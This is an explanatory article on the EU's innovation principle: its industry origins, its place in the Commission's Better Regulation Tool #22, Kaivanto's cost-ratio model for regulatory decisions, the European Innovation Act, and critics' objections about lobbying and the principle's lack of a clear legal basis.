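# The innovation principle in EU regulation and the AI Act

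## What the innovation principle says and how it entered EU policy

The innovation principle is a guideline under which officials who prepare or review European Union (EU) policies and laws should assess how these would affect innovation and address the effects they find. The European Risk Forum, a Brussels body funded by large companies and trade associations, launched the idea in 2013 as a counterweight to the precautionary principle, which was already in the EU treaties. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, later added the innovation principle to Better Regulation, its guidelines and toolbox for preparing, assessing and evaluating those laws.

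### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle allows lawmakers to act against a possible serious harm before the science is certain. Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) makes it one of the foundations of EU environmental policy, but the Treaty does not define it. Renda, Dell'Aquila and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle*, a study for the Commission, give a common formulation: where there is a risk of serious or irreversible harm, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. However, the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2015), found no universally accepted definition, and the versions it compared differ mainly in how much uncertainty can justify action.

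The Commission set out its own interpretation of the precautionary principle on 2 February 2000, in the *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). A communication states policy and has no legal force of its own, but this one has shaped the debate since. It extends precaution beyond the environment to human, animal and plant health. The EU's courts also broadened the principle, which now covers public health and consumer safety, according to Garnett and Parsons's *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*. The Commission's announcement that day, *EU's Communication on Precautionary Principle* (2000), says the principle applies where the scientific evidence is insufficient, inconclusive or uncertain.

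The Commission also attached conditions, which are reproduced in EMFs.info's *Extracts from the Summary of the EU Communication on the precautionary principle*. A precautionary measure should be proportional to the level of protection the authorities have chosen, non-discriminatory, and consistent with similar measures already in place. The authorities should examine the potential benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, with an economic cost-benefit analysis where appropriate and feasible. They should review the measure as new data come in, and it should be possible to make someone, perhaps the manufacturer, responsible for producing the missing evidence. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary, says that consumers must usually show that a product is dangerous, but that under the precautionary principle the authorities may require the producer or importer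 to show that it is not, which they must decide case by case.

So on paper, precaution in the EU has included weighing costs and benefits since 2000, and the costs could include an innovation that never reaches the market. But the conditions do not single out innovation, and they apply only to precautionary measures. Industry's 2013 proposal addressed the first gap, and its later versions the second.

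### Successive wordings

In October 2013 the chief executives of twelve companies, among them Bayer, BASF, Dow, Novartis, Philips and IBM Europe, wrote to the presidents of the Commission, the European Council and the European Parliament. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Looking for real transparency*, an open letter from a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes their complaint that "a simple reliance on the precautionary principle" was replacing the necessary balance of precaution and proportion. They proposed that "whenever precautionary legislation is under consideration" lawmakers should take its impact on innovation "into full account". Fondazione Giannino Bassetti's *The Innovation Principle* (2013), a summary by an Italian foundation, gives the same wording. In this form the principle is a check only on precautionary legislation, so it would cover a restriction on a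 suspect chemical but not a law on company accounts or train timetables.

The European Risk Forum's later wording drops this adjective. *The Innovation Principle* (Leonard 2016), an article in favour of the principle, quotes a version that applies "whenever legislation is under consideration" and under which the impact on innovation should be "assessed and addressed". The article dates this version to October 2013 too, although the letter from that month has the narrower wording. Dropping the adjective made the principle far wider and also less confrontational, since it now covered all legislation instead of singling out health and environmental law. Because of the word "addressed", officials are also supposed to do something about any harm to innovation they find, though the wording leaves open whether that means changing the rule, softening it for some firms or merely explaining why the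 harm is worth accepting.

The Commission's research department, the Directorate-General for Research and Innovation, narrowed the principle to certain kinds of innovation. In the version that Renda and colleagues quote, EU policy and law should aim at "encouraging innovations that help realise the EU's environmental, social and economic objectives". It would be hard to use this wording to support a product that pollutes more than the one it replaces. But the Commission also took on more than the companies had asked for, since encouraging useful innovation is a larger task than checking that a law doesn't harm innovation needlessly. The Commission describes a more modest task on its current page about the principle, *Ensuring EU legislation supports innovation*, where officials have to consider "the innovation dimension" of a law while upholding Europe's "rigorous standards".

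### From a letter to the toolbox

Jean-Claude Juncker, soon to head the Commission, told the European Parliament in July 2014 that Europe must not stifle innovation with "too prescriptive and too detailed regulations". Twenty-two chief executives wrote to him in response. Leonard puts their companies' spending on innovation at €30 billion a year. Corporate Europe Observatory dates the letter to November 2014 and quotes the executives' request that Juncker make the innovation principle "an overarching priority" of his term. Its chronology is based partly on documents it obtained under freedom-of-information rules.

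In June 2015 the Forum published a joint paper with two larger business groups, BusinessEurope and the European Round Table of Industrialists. BusinessEurope's *Better Framework for Innovation* (2015) widened the principle again, to policies as well as laws and to every EU institution, from first drafting through the negotiations between Parliament and Council to later reviews. Under its "innovation checklist", lawmakers should avoid "gold-plating", in which national governments add their own requirements to EU law. They should review rules regularly, though not so often that investors lose confidence. They should also leave firms room to manage technological risk, so that firms do not spend their research budgets on "defensive R&D", meaning research done only to comply with regulation. Finally, they should compare the risks of a new product with those of the alternatives, including keeping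 things as they are. Also in June 2015, Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, asked in a speech how to base regulation on an innovation principle as well as a precautionary one.

The phrase "innovation principle" entered an official Commission document on 15 December 2015. *Better regulations for innovation-driven investment at EU level* (2015), by European Commission staff, points out that the Better Regulation guidelines of May 2015 already included a "Research and Innovation Tool" for judging the effects of new proposals. It describes the tool as in line with the concept of an "innovation principle". A footnote to that phrase cites the joint business paper, so the Commission took the name from industry after it had already created the tool.

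Staff used the name but did not adopt industry's argument. They concluded that less regulation does not necessarily mean more innovation, and that the reverse does not hold either. They cited EU rules on energy efficiency and scrapped cars as having stimulated new technology, and said that assessing effects on innovation did not justify weakening rules where the public interest required strict ones. Much of this rested on a 2014 study by the economists Jacques Pelkmans and Andrea Renda. Renda and colleagues credit such scholarship with turning the principle into guidance on how to design rules, rather than the wave of deregulation industry had wanted. Renda is describing the influence of his own work, but the staff document supports his account.

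The Netherlands, which chaired meetings of the EU's national ministers in the first half of 2016, then promoted the principle. On 26 January its mission in Brussels hosted a conference with the three business groups, at which Moedas proposed a broader definition. On 27 May the ministers adopted *Research and Innovation friendly regulation* (2016), a set of Council conclusions that is a political statement and not legally binding. Point 4 states that the innovation principle "should be applied" when the EU considers, develops or updates policies and rules, and that this entails "taking into account the impact on research and innovation". The ministers endorsed the principle before anyone had settled what it would involve, and asked the Commission to work out how to use it and to evaluate its potential impact. A footnote to the same point reads, in full, "The Council recalls the precautionary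 principle." According to Corporate Europe Observatory, governments had disagreed over whether to include any such reassurance, and the Dutch mission argued that precaution was put in a footnote because mentioning it beside the innovation principle in the main text would have devalued it.

A month later, on 30 June 2016, the Commission's in-house think tank, the European Political Strategy Centre (EPSC), published a note on the principle. The EPSC worded the principle much as the Forum had, but called only for the impact on innovation to be fully assessed and left out the word "addressed". It suggested that the treaty articles promoting innovation and technological advance could together support an "implicit Treaty-based innovation principle", which lawmakers would have to balance against precaution, consumer protection, health and the environment. It also warned that a principle concerned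 only with costs to industry could lead to less regulation rather than better regulation.

The research department set up a task force in February 2017, and the revised toolbox appeared in July with a full chapter called *Tool #21. Research & Innovation*. Corporate Europe Observatory finds substantial overlap between this chapter and the business checklist of 2015. Some parts are indeed similar, and both texts use the term "defensive R&D". Other parts have no counterpart in the business paper, such as a warning that consultations tend to pick up the views of established firms and miss those of newcomers. The 2017 chapter mentions the innovation principle only in its reading list, while the present version, now Tool #22, refers to it in the first sentence.

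From there the term spread into legislation. In 2018, its mention in the draft law for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, caused a dispute. The Net-Zero Industry Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1735* (2024), names the principle. This law of 13 June 2024 aims to strengthen the manufacture of clean-energy technology.

### How Tool #22 works

The European Commission (2021) defines better regulation as making laws that achieve their objectives while being targeted, effective and easy to comply with, at the least possible burden. The main instrument for this is the impact assessment, in which officials describe the problem and the objectives, set out the options and estimate the likely effects of each before the Commission proposes a law. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the quality of the assessment. Tool #22, on research and innovation, is a chapter in the toolbox that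 officials consult for this work. The toolbox also has chapters on health, consumers, small firms, fundamental rights and the environment.

In the European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2023* (2023), work on the innovation principle begins at agenda-setting, before anything is drafted. Officials can use horizon scanning, a search for early signs of important developments, and foresight, which includes building several scenarios of the future. Both are most useful where technology changes quickly or where the EU has never regulated before. The Commission's research department helps on request.

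The impact assessment comes next, and here the chapter sets out four steps.

Officials first include questions about innovation in the public consultation and try to reach start-ups and research institutes. They then go through a checklist of fifteen yes-or-no questions, such as whether the measure could make it harder or easier to test a new product, whether the field is moving so fast that the law risks falling behind, and whether the measure could change the incentive to invest or expand a company in Europe rather than elsewhere. If the answers suggest an effect, good or bad, officials analyse it for each policy option.

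The third step concerns the design of the law, which involves trade-offs. A flexible rule leaves room for new solutions but can also leave firms unsure whether they comply. A very strict standard on a short deadline pushes companies towards existing technology, whereas an ambitious standard with enough time can stimulate radical innovation. The Commission has slightly changed its position on compliance costs. The 2017 version of the chapter stated that all such costs divert resources from other purposes. The 2023 version omits the word "all" and adds in a footnote that compliance costs can sometimes encourage innovation.

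In the fourth step officials choose among design options. The chapter offers five, each with a precedent in EU law.

| Design option | How it works | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experimentation clause | Authorities may admit a new technology that does not meet every legal requirement | Vehicle approval: a member state may approve a new concept, subject to the Commission's authorisation |
| Outcome-oriented rule | The law fixes a measurable goal and leaves the method open | Protective equipment: safety requirements without a prescribed material or technology |
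| Sunset clause | Some or all of a law lapses on a set date unless lawmakers extend it | The EU cybersecurity agency: a five-year mandate in 2004, permanent since 2019 |
| Test of alternatives | An applicant for approval must examine other solutions and justify its choice | Environmental impact assessment: developers outline the main alternatives they studied |
| Top-runner approach | When an innovation performs better, its performance becomes the new requirement | Industrial emissions: periodic updates of the best available techniques |

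The regulatory sandbox is a more elaborate form of the experimentation clause. Firms test an innovation in real conditions for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, and the regulator uses what it learns to improve the rules. The European Commission counts the AI Act and the Net-Zero Industry Act among the recent EU laws that provide for sandboxes. Tool #22 makes outcome-oriented rules the default unless there is a clear need to prescribe the method. Some of the options increase the burden on business. A test of alternatives gives applicants more work, and the top-runner approach tightens the law whenever one firm shows that better performance is possible.

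The last stage is implementation. Officials can use evaluations of existing laws to look for harm to innovation, and for several years they could also use innovation deals. In a deal, innovators who believed that an EU rule was hindering them met with the European Commission, national or local authorities and civil society to find out whether it was. The Commission modelled the scheme on the Dutch government's "Green Deals" and restricted it to innovations with little or no access to the market. A deal gave no exemption from the law unless the law itself allowed one. The aim was usually to clarify the rule, and if an obstacle remained, the Commission could consider an amendment.

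Between 2016 and 2020 participants completed two deals. One concerned treating wastewater with anaerobic membranes and reusing the water. The other examined whether EU law hampers the recycling or reuse of electric car batteries. According to the European Commission, early indications from these pilots were that several of the supposed barriers required clarifying the rules rather than changing them. Two cases are too few to generalise from, but they suggest that some complaints about regulation arise because people don't know what it permits.

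Tool #22 is guidance and cannot block a law. *Assessing the quality of European Impact Assessments* describes the toolbox as a supporting document offering guidance, tips and best practice. The checklist is "indicative", and officials weigh the design options case by case. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board can criticise an impact assessment that neglects innovation, but it judges the quality of the assessment, and the commissioners decide whether to propose the law. Some proposals have no impact assessment.

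The toolbox also does not bind the Parliament and the Council, which can rewrite a proposal once they receive it. In its communication *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* of 28 April 2026, the Commission announced a revision of the toolbox and complained that the two institutions do not in practice assess the impact of their own substantial amendments. It proposed a short common template for these assessments, with an entry for the effect on innovation. In 2015, the business groups had asked for scrutiny at that stage.

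## The case for weighing innovation against precaution

Supporters of the innovation principle argue that officials who want to avoid blame have a reason to block too much, because the harm from a wrong approval is easier to see than the harm from a wrong refusal. If a regulator approves a medicine that injures patients, the patients, their lawyers and the press know whom to blame. But if it blocks a medicine that would have saved lives, the people who die never learn what they missed, and no official has to resign. *Wake up, Europe. It’s Time to Get Serious About Innovation*, a 2025 article by Bhatti for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, describes an EU in which "stifling innovation carries no political cost and no institution defends it". Supporters therefore want officials to have to estimate the lost benefit before they decide, so that others can see it and hold them to account.

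Bhatti's example is a wastewater treatment technology, apparently the one in the innovation deal on water reuse. Bhatti writes that the Commission knew gaps in the rules were blocking the technology but left them in place because the technology was not entirely free of risk. In the Commission's own, milder account of the two innovation deals, several of the supposed barriers seemed to need only clarification. Bhatti also gives no figure for the risk or the benefit, so it is hard to tell whether the decision was overcautious.

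Supporters also point to Europe's economic record. Bhatti cites Mario Draghi's 2024 report on EU competitiveness, which says that no new European company has reached a market value of €100 billion in the last 50 years. *Boosting research and innovation in the EU* (Evroux and Esteves Fuinhas, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, counts 308 EU companies among the 2,000 that invest most in research and development, against 705 from the United States and 518 from China. These figures show a real gap, but not that precaution caused it. The briefing lists regulatory burdens alongside scarce private finance, a shortage of world-class innovation clusters and research money scattered across national budgets. Even *Comments to the European Commission Regarding the European Innovation Act*, a submission by the Washington think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), devotes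 five of its seven recommendations to other matters, such as venture capital and university patents.

### Three demands

Supporters share the argument about unseen losses but make different demands. The European Risk Forum wanted a check alongside precaution, and Paul Leonard's 2016 article defends the principle in that form. Lawmakers could still ban a product on uncertain evidence, but they would first have to find out what innovation would be lost. Any further duty depends on what "addressed" means in the Forum's wording.

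Another group cares more about how the EU writes its rules than about how much it regulates. Pelkmans and Renda, economists whose 2014 study Commission staff drew on, found that regulation can spur innovation but that prescriptive rules tend to hamper it more than flexible ones do. A law that requires a specific technology gives firms little reason to look for a better one, whereas a demanding target creates a market for the cheapest way to meet it. Evroux and Esteves Fuinhas report a more specific complaint from EARTO, an association of research organisations, that EU law imposes compliance duties on early prototypes and strict liability (liability without fault) even on non-commercial ones. Lawmakers could relax those duties until a product reaches the market without changing the standard for the finished product. People can support this kind of reform without thinking the EU is too cautious,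 and it can also produce stricter law.

ITIF wants the innovation principle to replace precaution. It had already applied the argument to AI in 2019, in a paper on ten ways the precautionary principle undermines progress in the field. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, quotes ITIF's claim that "speculative concerns" should not hold back "concrete benefits". The 2019 paper draws on the American writer Adam Thierer's idea of "permissionless innovation", under which people may try out a new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm, and society deals with any problems later.

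In October 2025, ITIF asked the Commission to replace the precautionary principle with the innovation principle as the guideline for EU digital regulation. It predicted that too much reliance on precaution would slow the spread of AI in Europe by raising costs, lowering quality and leaving consumers fewer options. It counted the EU's data protection law, the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act among the laws guided by precaution. That list is too broad, because the Digital Markets Act restrains the market power of the largest platforms, which is more a question of competition than of scientific uncertainty.

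ITIF also proposed an Office of Innovation Review inside the Regulatory Scrutiny Board. The office would review any EU regulatory action that affects innovation, not only the Commission's, and would push agencies either to promote innovation or to reach their goals with the least harm to it. It would want measures against risk to rest on "concrete evidence of harm". ITIF would also write innovation into the Treaty to make it binding on every institution.

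One of ITIF's requests fits poorly with the argument about unseen losses. Where a rule would clearly advance digital innovation, ITIF does not want the Board to require an estimate of its effect on employment. If the Board does require one, ITIF asks it to count gains in productivity and wages as well. This second request is fair because the Board would consider more of the rule's consequences, but the first would leave out possible job losses.

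Bhatti's proposal gives an innovation body more power than ITIF's does. A European Innovation Protection Board would supervise other EU bodies, such as the European Data Protection Board and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, and could overrule their decisions if they had not taken enough account of innovation. Bhatti says the aim is to give the innovation principle the same consideration as the precautionary principle, but the proposal would go well beyond that, because no EU board can overrule other bodies in the name of precaution. A board with power over data protection authorities would probably also conflict with the Treaty, which requires those authorities to be independent.

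Bhatti justifies such strong measures by arguing that the weak ones failed. The Commission's 2019 evaluation found that officials and stakeholders were unaware of the principle and lacked the skills to apply it. Bhatti calls this the EU's only evaluation, but Renda and colleagues completed another in April 2026. Low awareness is at least as strong an argument for training and enforcement as for a new board.

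### Kaivanto's model

Whether the two principles can work together depends on the version of each. Kim Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, sorts the versions by strength. The familiar weak precautionary principle, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, supports cost-effective measures against serious harm before the science is certain. A strong version, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin, does not mention costs, also covers lesser harms and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A "super-strong" version forbids the activity until science shows that the damage will not occur, which is a stricter standard of proof than any criminal court applies.

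The innovation principle also ranges from weak to super-strong. The weak form requires regulators to count everything society loses when they block an innovation, and Kaivanto thinks the Forum's wording, read conservatively, requires no more than that. Under the super-strong form, no other benefit can justify harm to innovation. Kaivanto puts ITIF's 2019 paper in this category, as a mirror image of super-strong precaution. The weak forms of the two principles are compatible because both compare finite losses, but the strong forms conflict because neither allows its own value to be traded against anything else.

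Kaivanto shows this with signal detection theory, a branch of statistics for decisions on noisy evidence. The regulator can make two errors. It can block an innovation that is harmless, or allow one that is harmful. Each error has a cost, measured against what the right decision would have brought, and each has a probability. Together they give an expected cost ratio:

R = (probability of harmless × cost of wrongly blocking) ÷ (probability of harmful × cost of wrongly allowing)

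The regulator then looks at the evidence, which the model reduces to a single score. Harmless products score 0 on average and harmful ones score d′, with the same random scatter around each average. The larger d′ is, the better science can tell the two apart. To keep expected costs as low as possible, the regulator should block when the score is more than R times as likely to come from a harmful product as from a harmless one. With normally distributed errors, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, this means blocking above the threshold

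x* = d′/2 + ln(R)/d′

If R is very small, the threshold is so low that practically any study result would lead the regulator to block the innovation. The regulator should therefore block it now rather than wait for a study, as weak precaution recommends. If R is very large, practically no result would justify blocking, so the regulator should allow the innovation now, as the weak innovation principle recommends. For values of R in between, the evidence can change the decision, and Kaivanto recommends that the regulator wait and monitor.

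For example, suppose a company offers hospitals an AI tool that decides which patients doctors see first, and the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the tool is harmful. Blocking a harmless tool would cost society €100 million in lost benefits, so the expected cost of wrongly blocking is 90% of that, or €90 million. If a harmful tool would do €500 million of damage, the expected cost of wrongly allowing it is €50 million. R is then 1.8, and without any useful evidence the regulator should allow the tool. If the possible damage is €2 billion and nothing else changes, the expected cost of wrongly allowing the tool rises to €200 million and R falls to 0.45. The regulator should then block the tool, even though it is still 90% likely to be harmless.

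The table adds two more extreme cases and a study of moderate quality (d′ = 1). "Wait" means the study has more than about a 0.4% chance of changing the decision. This cut-off comes from one of Kaivanto's illustrations.

| Damage if the tool is harmful (invented) | R | Without useful evidence | With a moderate study available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €30 million | 30 | Allow | Allow |
| €500 million | 1.8 | Allow | Wait |
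| €2 billion | 0.45 | Stop | Wait |
| €30 billion | 0.03 | Stop | Stop |

In the two middle rows, the study is the same but the amount at stake rises from €500 million to €2 billion. As a result, the share of harmless tools the regulator would block rises from 14% to 62%, and the share of harmful ones from 47% to 90%. Scientists conventionally accept a 5% rate of false alarms whatever the stakes, and Kaivanto regards the precautionary principle as a "patch" for the mismatch between that convention and what policy needs.

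The right-hand columns also suggest why people who distrust the science disagree so sharply with one another. If they think studies cannot tell safe products from dangerous ones, d′ is zero for them and waiting is no longer an option. Someone who puts R slightly above 1 then wants to remove all restrictions, while someone who puts it slightly below 1 wants a ban.

The costs depend on the proposed measure, so the model can be used to justify only a particular measure, not precaution in general. Banning the hospital tool, limiting its use and requiring a doctor to confirm each decision would all have different values of R. Measures can also cause harm. When governments phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, some of the substitutes turned out to warm the climate. Kaivanto adds such side effects to the cost of intervening, which makes an immediate stop harder to justify. Among the measures that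 pass the test for an immediate stop, the regulator picks the one with the highest net benefit.

Regulatory sandboxes fit into the middle of this scheme. A trial limited in time and scale limits the damage, so the regulator can wait and watch instead of choosing between a ban and full approval. But a small scale is not enough by itself. If the tool with €30 billion of possible damage goes to 1% of hospitals, and the benefits and damage shrink in proportion, R is still 0.03. The trial helps if supervisors can catch the harm early. If they could hold the damage to €10 million, R for the trial would be 0.9, well inside the range for waiting. The trial also improves the evidence and the cost estimates, a further benefit that the regulator would lose with a ban.

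Kaivanto thinks this works for specific applications of AI but not for general-purpose models, whose possible uses, including malicious ones, are too open-ended to list, let alone put a value on.

The same difficulty limits the model more widely, because a regulator often does not know the numbers. With €500 million of possible damage, the decision in the example changes at a probability of harm of about 17%. If experts' estimates range from 5% to 30%, the formula can support either decision. If nobody can put an upper limit on the damage, any row of the table could apply. Kaivanto concedes that interest groups will fight over these inputs, and the model cannot settle who is right. It also assumes that society's costs add up to one agreed figure, which leaves out who gains and who is harmed.

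Kaivanto's model can partly account for irreversible harm. A regulator who allows such harm loses the chance to decide later on better evidence, so Kaivanto adds the value of that chance to the cost of wrongly granting approval. To calculate this value, the regulator has to predict how quickly the science will improve and put a price on what would be lost. The model also requires finite costs, so it doesn't work for people who hold that no economic gain could justify the extinction of a species, because they treat that cost as infinite.

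Kaivanto's model gives little support to ITIF's demand for concrete evidence of harm. That demand sets the same bar whether the possible damage is €30 million or €30 billion, whereas in the model the bar should fall as the stakes rise. The model gives more support to the Forum's check, because calculating R requires an estimate of what blocking would cost.

### The European Innovation Act

ITIF's 2025 demands concerned the European Innovation Act, which the Commission was then preparing. Some other bodies wanted to change how the EU makes laws. The EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, trade unions and civil society groups, had recommended an "innovation stress test" for every new law and policy initiative, and the Commission consulted on the idea. In May 2026, the EU Textiles Ecosystem Platform's notice *European Innovation Act* (2026) still mentioned such a test for laws being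 prepared or revised.

By then the Act was late. The Commission had planned it for the first quarter of 2026, but according to Table.Media's *European Innovation Act* (2026), negative opinions from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board delayed it. ITIF had wanted to place the new office it proposed within this board.

The Commission finally proposed the Act on 9 September 2026. It has two main parts, according to the press release reproduced in *Forordning om europeisk innovasjon*, a page on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. The first would help companies raise money against patents and other intellectual property, through a common valuation method and a digital marketplace. The second would create a common procedure for public bodies that buy research and development. The Commission expects the first to unlock €10.2 billion a year in financing and the second to save public buyers €1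 billion a year.

Neither the press release nor the proposal's title mentions the innovation principle or a stress test. The title refers to measures for the "innovation ecosystem" and an amendment to the EU's trade mark regulation. Press releases leave out minor provisions, so the legal text may still include one or both, but the Commission did not present either as part of what the Act would achieve.

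Supporters got common principles for sandboxes, but in a weaker form than they had expected. The European Commission had said the Act would set a standard legal definition and basic principles. National ministers had asked in September 2025 for clear and "unbureaucratic" rules on EU-wide sandboxes, and Germany and Italy backed a common framework in January 2026. In September the Commission instead put its common principles into a separate proposal for a Council recommendation, which would not be binding. The proposal covers areas where EU law does not yet provide for sandboxes, so it excludes those under the AI Act. The Commission announced it in the same press release as the Act and did not mention the innovation principle or the stress test there.

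*National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) argues that the recommendation is more ambitious than it looks and could simplify regulation from the bottom up. That depends on whether national authorities choose to follow it. The template that the Commission proposed in April 2026 for assessing the Parliament's and the Council's amendments is more likely to give supporters of the innovation principle a check on the laws themselves.

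## The case against: an industry product with no clear legal basis

Critics object even to the mild form of the innovation principle, and many of them distrust it because of who wrote it.

### The Forum and its access to officials

Corporate Europe Observatory traced the principle's history using released Commission documents and a written reconstruction by the Dutch mission in Brussels. Until September 2018, the European Risk Forum's listed members included British American Tobacco and Philip Morris, the oil company Chevron, the chemical producers Dow, BASF and Bayer, and the trade associations for chemicals, plastics, fuels and nickel. The forum's only employee worked in the offices of FIPRA, a lobbying firm. Its chairman, Dirk Hudig, was a partner at FIPRA and had earlier lobbied for the chemical industry.

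The Forum mostly worked on procedure and left individual products to others. It told members that arguments about general procedural standards "can often form a valuable part of a wider issue-based campaign". But it had particular laws in mind. At a meeting with the Commission's research department in March 2015, it complained that REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, stigmatised certain groups of products, and argued that laws like this should trigger the innovation principle.

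The Dutch government gave the business groups unusual access. They met its officials in November 2015 and agreed with them to hold a joint conference in January. When a Council working group discussed the principle on 1 April 2016, most governments were unfamiliar with it. Six days later the business groups held a breakfast for the governments' attachés and invited the Dutch mission to explain what it wanted from the ministers' conclusions. The mission later called the breakfast "instrumental" in clarifying the idea. The Dutch parliament learned of the plan only after the ministers had adopted the conclusions.

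The tobacco companies' membership in the Forum was sensitive because a World Health Organization treaty restricts the industry's contacts with officials. The companies disappeared from the membership list just after Corporate Europe Observatory filed its requests for documents. Hudig replied that they had left voluntarily and had taken no part in launching or promoting the innovation principle. However, British American Tobacco appears as a participant in at least one meeting on the principle with the research department in 2017. The company may not have promoted the principle there, but it was closer to the project than Hudig's answer suggests.

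The overlap between the business checklist and the Commission's tool is weaker evidence of industry's influence. Corporate Europe Observatory points out that both are meant to limit compliance costs and gold-plating, and that both promote flexible rules, sunset clauses and more consultation. But Pelkmans and Renda had already argued for flexible rules in 2014, so industry and the Commission could both have taken that idea from them.

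If officials make better laws when they know the effect on innovation, the principle is useful regardless of who proposed it. But its origin helps predict how companies will use it. The firms that asked for it can afford to document possible losses in every consultation, and they had told the Commission which law they wanted to use it against. Officials therefore have good reason to check the firms' estimates of those losses independently.

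The Forum answers that the two principles complement each other. In 2005, when it was still part of a Brussels think tank, it called the precautionary principle "inconsistent with scientific approaches to policymaking", so either its views or its presentation had changed. Kurt Bock, then head of BASF, wrote in 2014 that precaution should take priority "where a real danger exists". The Swiss government's ethics committee on non-human biotechnology (ECNH) argues in *Does the precautionary principle need to be supplemented?* (2019) that this concedes less than it seems to, because precaution is meant for cases where nobody yet knows how likely the danger is.

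### Legal status

Oscar Alarik, a lawyer at a Swedish conservation society, told Corporate Europe Observatory that EU legal principles normally grow out of international declarations, long academic debate or the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. The innovation principle had none of these origins, and attempts to put it into national law in Germany and France had failed. Even the European Commission's 2019 *Study supporting the interim evaluation of the innovation principle* lists the lack of a clear legal basis among the principle's weaknesses.

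The main argument for the innovation principle comes from a 2016 note by the Commission's think tank, the EPSC, and from the work of Christian Calliess, a law professor in Berlin. These two sources are not independent of each other. In a footnote to *Towards a European Innovation Principle Endorsed by Better Regulation* (2020), Calliess discloses that he wrote the note while he was the EPSC's legal adviser, and that the 2020 text is a slightly different version of it. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the EPSC in 2018 how the note came about, it learned only that the two colleagues who initiated it had left.

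Calliess puts more weight on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights than on the Treaty articles on innovation. The Charter protects scientific freedom, the freedom to choose an occupation, and property, including intellectual property. Innovators mostly work by exercising these rights, so an authority that restricts them must show that its measure is suitable for the aim, that no milder measure would work as well, and that the measure strikes a fair balance between the aim and the right. Calliess adds that lawmakers have a positive duty to make these rights easier to exercise, for example through funding or better-designed rules. He infers the implicit principle of the EPSC note from the Treaty articles and the Charter together.

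EU law already protects innovators, which makes a new principle look less necessary. Calliess (2021) accepts this in *Das Innovationsprinzip*. He writes that researchers and companies can already invoke their Charter rights, and that a separate principle would change nothing because principles have less legal force than individual rights.

Legal scholars at the University of Leuven were more hostile. In a 2017 paper quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, they objected that the Forum's principle was "not a qualified principle" because it concerned only jobs, growth and competitiveness, while EU law also protects consumers and the environment. In the subtitle of *Towards an innovation principle*, Garnett, Van Calster and Reins (2018) asked whether it was "an industry trump" or a way of "shortening the odds on environmental protection". The Commission's later wording favours innovations that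 serve environmental and social goals as well as economic ones, which meets the 2017 objection at least formally.

The legal status matters because a legal principle gives one side an argument in court. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the test that EU courts apply to precaution. If studies cannot establish how large a risk is, but real harm to public health remains likely if the risk materialises, the precautionary principle justifies restrictions that are objective and non-discriminatory. A government can therefore defend a ban without first proving harm. In a 2000 case about the solvent trichloroethylene, the Court noted that it was hard to establish a threshold above which exposure became a serious risk, and it found no evidence on which to fault the national restrictions.

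An innovation principle of the same rank would help the company challenging the ban. The company could ask the Court to annul a law because lawmakers had ignored its effect on innovation, and the judges might have to weigh that effect against precaution. At present the company can argue that a law violates its Charter rights or is disproportionate, but an official's failure to follow Tool #22 would probably not be enough to get the law annulled. If Calliess is right about the weakness of principles, the company would gain mainly the procedural argument that lawmakers had ignored innovation.

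ITIF would create such a principle openly, by amending the Treaty. Geert van Calster, a law professor at Leuven, suspects that industry is using a slower method, getting the phrase into so many official documents that people come to believe it is a real principle.

### What counts as an innovation

The Forum's wording does not define innovation. At one of its events in November 2017, the pesticide industry complained about policies that blacklist substances considered indispensable, or considered innovative because of how many patents they have. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the principle would protect old products such as glyphosate-based weedkillers. Glyphosate is the Observatory's own example, but the number of patents is a poor test of innovation. *When innovation means progress* (2019), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes how drug companies patent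 small changes, such as turning a pill into a spray, to delay cheaper competitors.

Calliess's stricter definition requires an innovation to be new and to bring economic and social benefits. But people often cannot judge the benefits until much later. BEUC gives the example of hydrogenated oils, a breakthrough of the early twentieth century that gave the food industry cheap solid fat and consumers food that kept longer. The process also created trans fats, which scientists now agree should be removed from food. An official applying Calliess's definition at the time would have counted hydrogenation as an innovation.

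Officials could instead favour technologies they expect to serve society, but free-market supporters of innovation object to this. *A British Innovation Principle* (2021), published by the IEA, a London think tank, criticises the EU for mixing general support for innovation with industrial policy, and questions whether governments can identify which future technologies will be desirable.

A vague definition does limited harm if officials only have to run a simple check, because they can list everything a law would hinder and then decide which items are worth keeping. The definition matters much more if "addressed" means that they have to protect everything on the list.

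### Redundancy and balance

BEUC considers the innovation principle unnecessary because the Commission's impact assessments already cover innovation, along with effects on consumers and the environment. The Commission's 2000 communication also made weighing costs and benefits part of applying the precautionary principle. The best reply is that these requirements do little if officials neglect them, and the 2019 evaluation found that many officials did not know the innovation principle or how to apply it.

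Supporters of the innovation principle could also cite one of BEUC's own examples. Before REACH, EU law required safety data for newer chemicals but not for older ones, so companies had little incentive to develop safer substitutes. REACH corrected this by basing the data requirements for all chemicals on how much of each a company produces. A serious study of the earlier law's effect on innovation might have exposed the problem sooner, and fixing it did not require lowering safety standards.

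Critics also fear that the principle would bias decisions in favour of industry. Ulrich Eckelmann, general secretary of the trade union federation IndustriAll Europe, asked why there should be no principle for good jobs, social justice or equality. BEUC adds that businesses often get the benefits of an innovation while consumers bear the risks, and that harm may appear only years after the profits. It says it knows of no robust method for quantifying the risks and benefits of looser rules.

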